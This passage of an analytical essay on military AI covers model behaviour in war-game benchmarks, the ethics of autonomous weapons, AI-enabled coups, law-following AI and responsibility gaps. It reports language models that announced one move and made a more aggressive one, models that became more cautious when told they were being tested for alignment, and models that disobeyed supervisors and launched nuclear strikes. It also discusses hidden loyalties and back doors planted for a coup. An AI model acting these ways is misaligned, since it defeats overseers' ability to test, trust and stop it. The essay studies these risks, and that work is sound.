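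A later benchmark suggests that a model's size affects how well it complies with the law of war. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Experts in military law annotated each scenario, and some contained dilemmas such as human shields or a military target beside a protected building. The leading closed models, which companies run on their own servers, mostly complied with the law. Small models designed for local devices broke it, at worst, in nearly 70% of cases.

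Performance also fell sharply when the researchers compressed the models to fit on weaker hardware or removed information from the scenarios. Making models set out their reasoning before answering reduced violations. These findings are a problem for armies because a unit whose communications are jammed may lose its link to a large model in a distant data centre. It would then have to rely on a small model with incomplete information and little time to reason at length.

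### Conduct against an opponent

Early studies of how language models behave in international crises tested older systems. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, tended to escalate simulated conflicts, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The same year Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China.

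Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

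The models often announced one thing and did another. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its least aggressive moves, but in the middle of the scale, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than announced. Its opponents could see this record but failed to adjust. Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield use, featured in 95% of games. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

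Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. Its win rate rose from zero without a deadline to 75% with one, and its use of tactical nuclear weapons rose from 17% of games to all of them. In one game, Gemini predicted from GPT-5.2's record of restraint that it would make a conventional attack on the final turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the game's random accident rule turned into all-out nuclear war.

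The rules explain much of this aggression. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to how much further it had escalated, and a large enough lead won the game, so conceding moved a side closer to defeat. The models also received character sketches of the leaders they played, one of whom was unpredictable and tolerant of risk. The high rate of nuclear use is therefore weak evidence of what the models would advise in a real crisis. The territory rule doesn't explain the effect of deadlines as easily, because it applied with or without them. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the storylines.

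*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, without rewarding escalation. It used 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 questions, and asked each question five times. In the scenarios about escalating a crisis, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 had used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games. A game contains many decisions, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the set-up matters at least as much as the model.

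The models answered inconsistently. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Some of this variation came from the test itself, because Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options each time and used a setting that allows random variation. Staff could make the output more repeatable by changing that setting, but this would not improve the advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

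Even newer models react strongly to small changes in wording. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) told 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to act as a leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war. Chupilkin gave them forecasts of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost, and they rated their willingness to start the war from 0 to 100. The average rating was 20.7. It fell to 7.3 when Chupilkin added one sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values", and every model's average went down.

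The added sentence also changed which forecast had the largest effect, from the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models to civilian deaths for 12 of them. The imaginary war was meant to force another government to change its policy, which would normally violate the United Nations Charter, so a score of zero is arguably correct whatever the forecasts. The scenario is far simpler than a real decision, but the result is still a problem for any armed force that tests a model before buying it, because the model may look more cautious in an obvious safety test than it will be in use.

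These studies show that a model's behaviour in one set-up is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. A commander's superiors need to know roughly what he will do when the situation changes, and an enemy would have good reason to look for the wording or deadline that changes a model's behaviour. Because each study used different scenarios and rules, they do not show whether newer models are more or less warlike than older ones.

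### Prediction and judgement

Even if software became consistent and always produced workable plans, many critics would still say it could not command, because AI supplies predictions and command requires judgement. A prediction is an estimate of what is true or what will happen. Commanders need judgement to decide what to aim for, how much harm to civilians is acceptable for a given military gain, and how much risk to take with their own soldiers.

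In the farmhouse example, suppose the software estimates an 87% chance that the building is a command post and a 50% chance that a family of four is at home. If a strike would kill everyone inside, the expected number of civilian deaths is 0.5 × 4 = 2. Under the rule of proportionality, the commander must judge whether two expected deaths are excessive for an 87% chance of destroying a command post. Better sensors could improve both estimates, but they could not settle that question, and two conscientious commanders could disagree about it even with the same numbers.

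Wilcox and Metcalf similarly argue that command decisions depend too much on context for software that learns from past examples to make them. They cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who found no meaningful pattern in command decisions since the Korean War. US Army doctrine calls command an art and control a science, and Wilcox and Metcalf accept that machines can help with control.

The main reply is that human commanders also rely heavily on patterns, and do so while tired and frightened. Wilcox and Metcalf begin their article with a fictional officer who senses a trap by instinct developed over twenty years of service. Her experience plays roughly the same role as a model's training data. If past command decisions contain no useful pattern, her experience should not help her much either. Stress also made the people in DASH-3 forget their briefing, even though they were trained professionals.

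Language models also make it harder to separate prediction from judgement. A model that rates its willingness to start a war is weighing the chance of success against civilian deaths, at least in its output. No commander or government chose the weight given to each, and a single sentence can change it. Officers may be inconsistent too, but Drinkall, Jensen and colleagues, and Chupilkin did not put their questions to human officers, so their studies cannot show whether officers would do better.

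The argument from judgement is therefore stronger as a claim about who should decide than as a claim about what software can do. A government could choose the terms, for example by forbidding any strike with more than one expected civilian death, and software could apply that limit more consistently than a tired officer. But a person would still have made the judgement, earlier and without seeing the farmhouse. A fixed limit can also be too strict for one target and too loose for another.

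Better software would not solve the problem of who answers for the outcome. A program can generate reasons for a decision, but it cannot be demoted or imprisoned, whether or not it makes sense to blame a machine. An armed force that let software make a commander's decisions would still need a person in the commander's post to answer for them, as General Votel did for the raid in Yemen.

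## Is it right to replace soldiers and officers with machines?

Few people object to a robot that carries ammunition under fire in a soldier's place. The moral dispute is about machines that decide whom to attack, and about what happens to a state when its armed forces no longer depend on people who can refuse an order. Some opponents of replacement appeal to the dignity of the victims, but it is hard to condemn autonomous weapons on that ground without also condemning artillery. The argument about soldiers' ability to refuse orders avoids that problem because it concerns who holds power rather than how people die.

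### Keeping soldiers out of danger

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that armed forces often have a duty to use remotely piloted drones instead of crewed aircraft. His first premise, which he calls the principle of unnecessary risk, is that someone who orders another person to pursue a good goal must not expose that person to a risk of death that doesn't help achieve that goal. His second premise is that a drone can carry out some missions as well and as justly as a crewed aircraft. He concludes that commanders should use drones for those missions unless they have a strong reason not to.

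Some critics find it unfair or cowardly to kill without any risk to oneself. *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2014) quotes Strawser's reply that drones are "an extension of a long historical trajectory" of moving fighters away from their enemies. That seems a good answer, since nobody thinks a gunner should stand closer to the enemy to make the fight more even.

The condition that the drone must do the job "as justly" is more important. If a pilot overhead would notice children whom the drone's camera misses, the drone has only moved the risk from the pilot to the children, and the duty no longer applies. Strawser meant the principle for remotely piloted drones, and he later co-wrote one of the best-known arguments against weapons that pick their own targets.

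### Obeying the laws of war

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has made the most influential case for letting machines select targets. He argues that human soldiers often break the laws of war, in part because they are frightened or angry, or see what they expect to see. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. A robot, he argues, feels neither fear nor anger, may have better sensors, and can wait until it is surer of its target because it has no life to lose. Arkin concludes that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. If they did, fewer civilians would die, and armies would have a strong reason to use them.

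Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher and one of Arkin's main critics, accepts part of this. In anti-submarine warfare or air combat, there are few civilians and military machines are fairly easy to recognise. In a town, a weapon would have to tell a rifle from a folded umbrella. It would also have to tell a man lying in ambush from a man the law protects because he is too badly wounded to fight, and judge whether an attack was worth the expected harm to civilians.

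Sparrow also disputes the standard, arguing that an army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse itself by pointing out that other armies kill three. This is right about negligence, but many civilians die through honest mistakes, and it is hard to see why fewer of those deaths would not be better. The difficult case is a commander who launches a weapon knowing that it will misidentify one target in fifty. When it does, he has not made an honest mistake, but he has not been careless either if every alternative was worse.

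Critics of Arkin often compare the robot with an ideal soldier. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) objects that this soldier perceives accurately and understands rationally, while real soldiers often do not. In a reply, the legal scholar Marta Bo rejects pitting humans against machines and challenges the claim that autonomous weapons will be more accurate than people. Pitting them against each other is certainly too simple, because a weapon's accuracy would depend partly on human judgement. In the farmhouse example, people chose the autonomous weapon's search area and the profile of a command post.

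*Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) also criticises Arkin's premise about emotion, pointing out that systematic killing was a feature of colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide. People could organise those crimes without anger. This is a good reason not to treat calm as a safeguard when orders are criminal, but it does not show that a machine with lawful orders would kill more civilians than a frightened young soldier.

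In *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military* (2023), Meerveld and colleagues make a related argument about decision support, which they say is neglected in a debate that concentrates on autonomous weapons. They argue that commanders owe it to civilians and their own troops to decide as well as they can. People under pressure overlook and forget things, and software can help them at every stage of planning, so refusing that help can be irresponsible.

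The conclusion follows only if officers decide better with the software than without it, and that has to be established for each tool. In the Pacific wargame at the US Army War College, a team nearly lost the game because of a bad plan from the software. The argument also depends on how the army uses the time it saves. It applies well to software that helps a staff look for civilians near a target, but software that lets the same staff approve twice as many targets a day may not reduce harm.

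### A mistake in Khost

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) defends human judgement by describing a case in which it failed. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they shot at the wrong location. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

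Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented this. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But he argues that in close combat on the ground, a machine should inform the decision and never make it. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A soldier uses the context to work out which, whereas software compares the image with patterns it has learned.

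The story is better evidence for using software as an adviser than for Ramos's claim about judgement. He had air support, good communications and elite troops, and he was still wrong. All his sources agreed, perhaps because everyone had just heard that the enemy was close and was looking for them. A program given the same reports might have reached the same conclusion, although one that also had every Ranger's position could have raised an alarm. Ramos's claim that AI is structurally incapable of replacing people in such fighting is a prediction about future software, and his own case cannot confirm it.

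After the shots, Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. This was the only thing he clearly added as a human, and it is a reason to have a person in charge, even one who identifies targets no better than a machine.

### Dignity and respect

Some opponents would reject autonomous weapons even if the weapons never hit a civilian. Peter Asaro, an American philosopher of technology, and Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, made the best-known versions of this argument in 2012 and 2013. They hold that nobody may take a human life without recognising the victim as a human being and weighing the reasons for the killing. Because a machine can do neither, they argue, it violates the dignity of the people it kills, including enemy soldiers whom the law allows an army to attack.

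But much of ordinary war fails the same test. An artillery crew that fires at a grid reference 20 kilometres away knows nothing about the people there, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, adds that people disagree about what dignity means, and that opponents have struggled to name a property that all autonomous weapons and no others have, and that always conflicts with dignity.

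Sparrow tried to repair the argument in 2016. He began with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, whatever we do to a person must express an attitude to him as a person. When a robot picks the target, it seems that nobody has any attitude to the victim at all. But Sparrow conceded that a robot may only be the tool of the officer who launches it, much as a cruise missile is. He therefore put most of the weight on a second argument:

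1. The ethics of war requires respect for the enemy's humanity. That is why it is a crime to mutilate the dead, who can no longer suffer.
2. What counts as disrespect depends partly on shared conventions, as it does with corpses.
3. Widespread revulsion at the idea of killer robots indicates that people regard their use as deeply disrespectful.
4. To use such weapons is therefore wrong in itself, and states have good reason to ban them by treaty.

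Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, replied that autonomous weapons only seem to differ from accepted ones. They also argued that if a robot would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, and sending the soldiers would be permissible, then sending the robot is consistent with respect. In his rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), Sparrow warned against calling a weapon evil on the grounds that it can never spare civilians, since even anti-personnel mines can spare them inside a marked and fenced field. He objects to the attitude that using a weapon expresses, which a lower death toll would not change.

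The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* defends Sparrow on similar lines. It responds to Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, who observed that robots kill people in ways the law already permits human soldiers to use. The article accepts this but says the concern is what moral agents owe one another, regardless of how the victim dies.

Sparrow's third premise is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is mixed. In a 2013 American survey, 55% of respondents opposed weapons that choose targets and fire on their own, but nobody asked them why. In a 2021 survey published by Human Rights Watch, about 61% were opposed, and two-thirds of those said that such weapons would cross a moral line. A large minority of everyone surveyed, about 40%, therefore held the moral objection. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries,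 separates two features that people might dislike: that an AI system helps to kill, and that it acts without human approval. People who object to the first may simply dislike killing.

Even a real convention would not settle the matter. Respect for other people's feelings about how soldiers die is a reason to avoid a weapon, but a weak one if the alternative kills more civilians. The argument is therefore strongest when autonomous weapons save no lives, but in those cases an army would have little moral reason to use them.

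### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Strawser argued in 2015 that there is something wrong with sending a machine to kill in war, because it acts for no reasons. Suppose a racist joins the army because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnic group, but he follows every rule and shoots only lawful targets. Most people would still think it wrong to send him into battle if someone else could go, even though the same enemies would die. They infer that killing in war should be done for the right reasons, such as stopping an aggressor, which a machine cannot do. They allow that saving enough lives could outweigh this objection.

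They also argued that no set of rules can capture moral judgement, so no programmer could write it into a machine. This argument is weaker now, because current models learn from examples rather than from rules that somebody wrote down. Whether learning from examples gives a machine reasons of its own is a separate question, so the first argument still applies.

Michael Robillard rejects both this argument and the one Sparrow made in 2007, that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what such a weapon does. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, he says the critics incoherently imagine a machine that makes real decisions but bears no responsibility for them. If the weapon is a genuine agent, he argues, it can bear responsibility and may also have rights. Otherwise, it is the physical form of an institution, the product of many people's decisions, and the reasons that matter are those of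 the people who designed, bought and launched it.

For existing weapons, the second description is clearly closer to the truth, and it greatly weakens the racist-soldier example. A commander who launches a drone to stop an invasion has the right reason. But his reason applies to a type of target in an area, and he may know nothing about the particular people who die. Someone who thinks each killing needs its own justification will find Robillard's answer incomplete, but they should then be troubled by artillery too.

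### Wars without casualties

Another objection is that leaders will go to war more often if machines do the fighting, including when they should not. Leaders hesitate to start wars partly because their own soldiers will die and voters will blame them, and using machines means fewer of those soldiers die.

Some evidence suggests that leaders think this way. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that American air operations in Libya, which included drone strikes, did not amount to "hostilities" under the law that limits how long a president can fight without lawmakers' approval. One reason it gave was that American forces faced little risk of casualties. A single case cannot show how many more wars there would be, and much of that campaign used crewed aircraft.

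The objection also applies to cruise missiles, remotely piloted drones and even body armour, as Sparrow acknowledges, so it cannot show that autonomy in particular is wrong. Lower risk to soldiers would also make it easier to fight a justified war, such as one to stop a massacre, so the overall effect depends on which wars the fear of casualties now prevents. Machines also do not guarantee a war without losses. Ukraine and Russia both use enormous numbers of drones, and many of their soldiers still die.

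### Soldiers who refuse

Human soldiers can also refuse orders. They must obey lawful orders, and in most armed forces they may presume that an order is lawful. Soldiers who disobey because they think an order is unlawful risk punishment if a court later disagrees. But they must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, one that any reasonable person would see is criminal. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, soldiers who carry out such an order cannot use the order as a defence.

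The idea of a manifestly unlawful order owes much to an Israeli case. On 29 October 1956, a border police commander told his officers to shoot anyone found outside after a new curfew, although villagers working in the fields had not heard of it. In the village of Kafr Qasim, his men killed nearly 50 people on their way home. Officers in some neighbouring villages had the same order but held their fire. The court that convicted several of the killers wrote that a "black flag" flies over such an order. The case also shows how weak a check the duty to refuse such orders can be, since the men at Kafr Qasim obeyed, and all those convicted were free by 1960.

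A more recent refusal concerned political power. Late on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun later testified that a superior had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the building, and that he told the troops following him not to cross a bridge on the way. Other soldiers moved slowly, and the lawmakers had time to vote against martial law. Yoon lifted it within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their duties half-heartedly.

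### Coups with machines

A leader who wants to seize or keep power illegally has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, police officers and civil servants. Some of them may refuse, stall or warn others, and a leader who expects this may never try. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check, because a leader needs far fewer people if machines can do their work. A small group could then take power where an army of humans would have stopped it.

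They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly build forces that are loyal to him personally. Someone with access to a system's development could give it a secret loyalty that stays hidden until the coup. Or a few people in a company or government could have sole use of the most capable systems and use them to plan and carry out a coup.

The ground robots in Ukraine show that an army able to act without people's cooperation is still far off. People drive most of them, and people also load, repair and recharge them, so the operators and mechanics could refuse orders. But a coup may need only enough force to hold a parliament, a broadcaster and a few ministries for a day or two, so the danger could arise long before machines have replaced most soldiers.

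A second objection is that soldiers are a poor defence against coups, because they are usually the ones who carry them out. Machines that refused to take part in one would be an improvement on officers who plot. The argument therefore does not show that human armies are always safer, since much depends on whom the machines obey and whether they would ever refuse.

### Building machines that refuse

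*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build AI agents that serve their users but refuse to break a core set of laws for them, including constitutional and criminal law. The paper is concerned with agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts, above all in government. It uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its user and has no other constraint.

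*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) takes an example from US Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in which a president orders SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse, and would know they could go to prison if they obeyed. No one can imprison an AI agent, and fines and lawsuits after the event would do little, because American law gives officials and the state wide immunity. The agent therefore has to refuse the order when it is given.

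The law currently imposes duties only on persons, so a program cannot break it. O'Keefe and colleagues would make AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this their central innovation and compares it with existing legal categories, including one in Spanish law. Language models can read the law as it stands, so engineers would not have to translate it into code, as older proposals assumed they would. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if the agency first proves, by a fixed method, that they obey the law.

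That proof would be hard to give. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone could be sure that an agent obeys the law as carefully when nobody is watching, or that it has no back door that a secret phrase would open. Both worries are realistic. In Chupilkin's experiment, models became more cautious about war once they were told of a test, which supports the first worry. As for the second, a back door would be a good way to hide the secret loyalties that Davidson and his co-authors fear.

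A machine's willingness to disobey is also dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes simulations by Xu and colleagues in which some language models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. An army needs a machine that refuses unlawful orders and obeys all others, including an order to stop. A later report by O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describes law-following AI as a "plausibly desirable" form of technology, which is more cautious than the original proposal.

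Even for a reliable machine, somebody has to decide whose interpretation of the law it follows. If it follows the government's, a president who plans a coup needs only a lawyer willing to write that the order is legal. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan raise the opposite worry, that requiring AI agents to follow the law could intrude on the president's authority to interpret it for the executive branch. They think there are good arguments against this objection but do not regard it as settled. If the machine applies its own interpretation, the company that trained it gains a veto over an elected government, and two models may give different answers about the same order.

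Courts would be the natural judges, but they are slow. South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to rule on a crisis that had lasted about six hours. Colonel Cho had to decide what to do before the court ruled, as would a machine in his place.

One compromise would be to give machines roughly the same rule as soldiers: refuse manifestly unlawful orders, obey the rest, and leave doubtful cases to the courts. This would cover orders to murder a political rival or shoot villagers on their way home. It would help less against a careful usurper, who would declare an emergency, cite the constitution and give orders that looked lawful individually. Human soldiers can also miss the pattern in such orders, but the thousands of soldiers in an army may reach different conclusions, while a thousand copies of one program would probably all reach the same one.

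## Who is morally responsible when a machine makes the decision?

When an autonomous weapon wrongly kills people, someone usually deserves blame for an earlier decision, such as launching it in the wrong place, testing it badly or ignoring its previous mistakes. Some philosophers argue that machines that learn and choose their own targets will also cause wrongful deaths for which nobody deserves blame. Such deaths can happen, but they are rarer than these philosophers suggest, and human soldiers cause them too.

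### When blame is fair

Blame usually requires some control over what happened and some knowledge of what might result. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, adds that ignorance is an excuse only if it was reasonable, so a driver who runs a red light is still to blame even if she had never heard of the rule.

A person can also be answerable without being blameworthy. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, calls people answerable if they owe others an explanation of a decision, and perhaps an apology. A surgeon whose patient dies in a risky but sensible operation owes the family an explanation, even though she did nothing wrong.

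In many cases involving lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), it is easy to say who is responsible. If an engineer programs a weapon to hunt civilians, the engineer is to blame. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of the debate, contrasts these with hard cases, in which the weapon does harm although no human acted maliciously or carelessly. The dispute about responsibility gaps concerns the hard cases.

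### Machines that learn

The term "responsibility gap" comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), a paper about learning machines in general. Traditionally, the maker is responsible if a machine fails to perform as specified, and the operator is responsible for misusing a machine that does. Matthias argued that this division fails when a machine learns, because neither maker nor operator can predict what it will do. In his view, society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot cover everything they do.

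Matthias's argument is less persuasive when people can predict how often a machine will fail, even if they can't predict when. For example, testers may know that a weapon mistakes another building for a command post in about one in a hundred attacks, though nobody knows which building it will be. The argument is strongest when even the kind of mistake is a surprise. An army can reduce the risk of such surprises by freezing the software before launch, so that the weapon runs the same program the testers examined.

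### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the gap into an argument against autonomous weapons. He imagines an uncrewed aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for fighters. It kills them deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much, or to frighten other soldiers, or to avenge destroyed robots. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks who should stand trial instead, and argues as follows:

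1. In a just war, it must be possible to hold someone morally and legally responsible for the deaths, especially those of civilians.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. If they warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. A machine that learns will also make choices they could neither predict nor control, and parents do not answer for what their children do after leaving home.
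3. The commander is not responsible once the machine really chooses its own targets, because his orders influence its actions without determining them.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. No plausible candidate remains, so using such weapons violates the condition in step 1 and is wrong.

Sparrow defends step 1 partly as a matter of respect. An army that lets nobody answer for killing its enemies treats them like vermin, he says, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they died. He also argues, more practically, that courts cannot deter war crimes if they can never identify a criminal. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to a weapon that makes such deaths typical, as he thinks anti-personnel mines do.

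Sparrow argues that if an army blamed the commander anyway, it would punish officers for things they could not control. He concludes that using autonomous weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill, if nobody answers for the deaths, or to the officer who has to take the blame.

Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. He accepts that using a merely unreliable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, where the commander knows that some shells may land in the wrong place and is responsible for the decision to fire. The Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia searched for types of object that people had listed in their code, so they are much closer to artillery than to Sparrow's aircraft.

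### Punishing a machine

A court could lock up or destroy a robot, or fine one that earned wages. Sparrow argues that punishment has to make the offender suffer, so these measures might satisfy a desire for revenge but would not be punishment. The suffering must also matter morally, so that if the robot later turned out to be innocent, people would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it and owed it something. A robot that met this test would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone, since its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death.

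One objection is that courts punish companies, which cannot suffer either. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, answer that fining a company works because it hurts people who would otherwise have received the money. A robot contains no people who could be hurt in this way. The philosopher Daniel Tigard, whom Oimann quotes, suggests that people could still sanction a machine by restricting its uses or rewriting its code. These measures are sensible for a dangerous machine, but they are repairs of the kind an engineer would make to a faulty lift.

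Machines might one day be able to suffer. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* imagines surgeons replacing a person's nerve cells one by one with microchips that do the same job, and asks whether it would be absurd to think the person could still feel pain. But feeling pain would not be enough to make a machine blameworthy. Dogs feel pain, and nobody holds a dog morally responsible for knocking over a vase. Step 4 is sound for current weapons.

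### Child soldiers and unfit soldiers

Sparrow supports his argument by comparing machines to child soldiers. A child with a rifle can choose whom to shoot, so the officer who sent him does not fully control him. But the child understands too little to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects machines to remain in the same position for the foreseeable future, too independent for their commander to be responsible and too limited to be responsible themselves.

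Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite conclusion from the comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, abducted children and armed them, and Kony and his adult lieutenants are clearly to blame for what those children did. Simpson and Müller argue that giving a weapon to someone who lacks the skill or moral understanding to use it is at least negligent, and that people who do so are responsible for the results. They contrast this with the murder of the toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-olds in 1993. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible for it. But no adult had armed those boys or sent them out to kill, whereas somebody always does both with an autonomous weapon.

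Schieman makes a similar point about an adult in *The Soldier's Share*. Steven Green, an American private in Iraq, took part with other soldiers in the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl, and shot her parents and six-year-old sister. The Army had waived its usual standards to enlist him despite his criminal record. Before the murders, he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. His superiors also deserve blame for leaving an obviously unfit man armed among civilians, though none of this makes Green less guilty.

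Schieman also argues that commanders are responsible for judging what a machine is fit to do. He cites Captor, an American naval mine from the 1970s that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. Captor could not detect whether there was a war on, so its users had to choose when and where to lay it. He says commanders should assume that a machine understands less than it seems to, and limit its weapons and where it operates so that a mistake cannot be catastrophic. The "soldier's share" in his title is responsibility for the killing itself, as distinct from the decision to go to war, and he thinks humans bear all of it.

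Green gave his superiors plenty of warning, whereas a machine may pass every test and then fail, which weakens the comparison. Schieman replies "so much the worse for fairness" to the charge that blaming the commander would be unfair, arguing that command has always been a heavy burden. Schieman thus accepts half of Sparrow's conclusion, that the officer may suffer an injustice. An army can require its officers to answer for everything under their command, but that requirement does not make a careful officer blameworthy.

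### What the commander controls

Step 3 of Sparrow's argument depends on what it means to control an outcome. Himmelreich proposes that a commander controls an outcome if there is an order he can give for which two things are true:

- If he gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
- If he did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander orders a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. By this definition he did not control the bombing of that column, because in slightly different circumstances the same order would have led to a different attack or to none. But he did control the broader outcome that a weapon was patrolling the region and might bomb something, since nobody there would have faced that risk without his order.

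Himmelreich compares this to a killer who has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which victim dies, but he is plainly responsible. In another example, without bad intentions, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die. He has to explain why the attempt was worth the risk, but he deserves blame only if he was reckless or negligent.

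Critics can object that the broader outcome, "the weapon may bomb something or nothing", is true of every launch, so controlling it is little more than controlling the launch. That control is enough to make the commander answerable for taking a risk, which is all Himmelreich claims. Sparrow wants more because he thinks relatives should learn why these particular people died. Himmelreich's commander can tell them why he launched the weapon but not why it selected their son, though an artillery officer could not explain why a stray shell hit him either.

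Himmelreich thinks the commander usually meets the knowledge condition too, since anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes misidentify people. His argument is less convincing for Sparrow's aircraft, which recognises the surrender and kills anyway. An army can measure misidentification on a test range, but a machine may behave differently in combat than in a test. Chupilkin's language models changed their behaviour when he told them they were being tested. A commander who had no reason to expect the machine to deliberately kill people who had surrendered has a much better excuse than one who knew its error rate.

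*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further than Himmelreich and argues that people can be blamed for harm even if they had no control at the moment it happened. Suppose a driver who knows he has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He can be blamed because he chose to drive knowing the risk, even though he had no control over the car by then. The example works well for commanders, who also make the relevant choice beforehand. However, it does not show how large a risk must be before taking it is wrong, since healthy drivers also run a small risk of losing control.

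### Who else made the decision?

If Robillard is right that an autonomous weapon only carries out human decisions, the people who designed, bought and launched Sparrow's aircraft are each responsible for their part in the bombing.

Oimann objects that solutions of this kind often answer a different question. Finding someone responsible for a weapon's design does not show who is responsible for its use, just as a gunmaker's duty to produce a safe rifle does not replace the shooter's responsibility for firing it. But she notes that autonomous weapons blur this distinction, because developers make some of the targeting decisions that users once made. In the farmhouse example, the people who chose the training data did part of the gunner's job months earlier, without seeing the target.

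With so many people involved, it may be hard to work out how much blame each deserves. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Belgium in 1987 and nearly 200 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked that they were closed, and the ship's design made matters worse. It was hard to divide the blame, but several people were at fault. There is a true responsibility gap only if people die even though everyone did their job properly.

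*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap results from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions and is not inherent in the technology. This explanation fits cases in which nobody had the job of checking the weapon or nobody kept records, but not cases in which the institution took every reasonable precaution and the weapon still made a mistake.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

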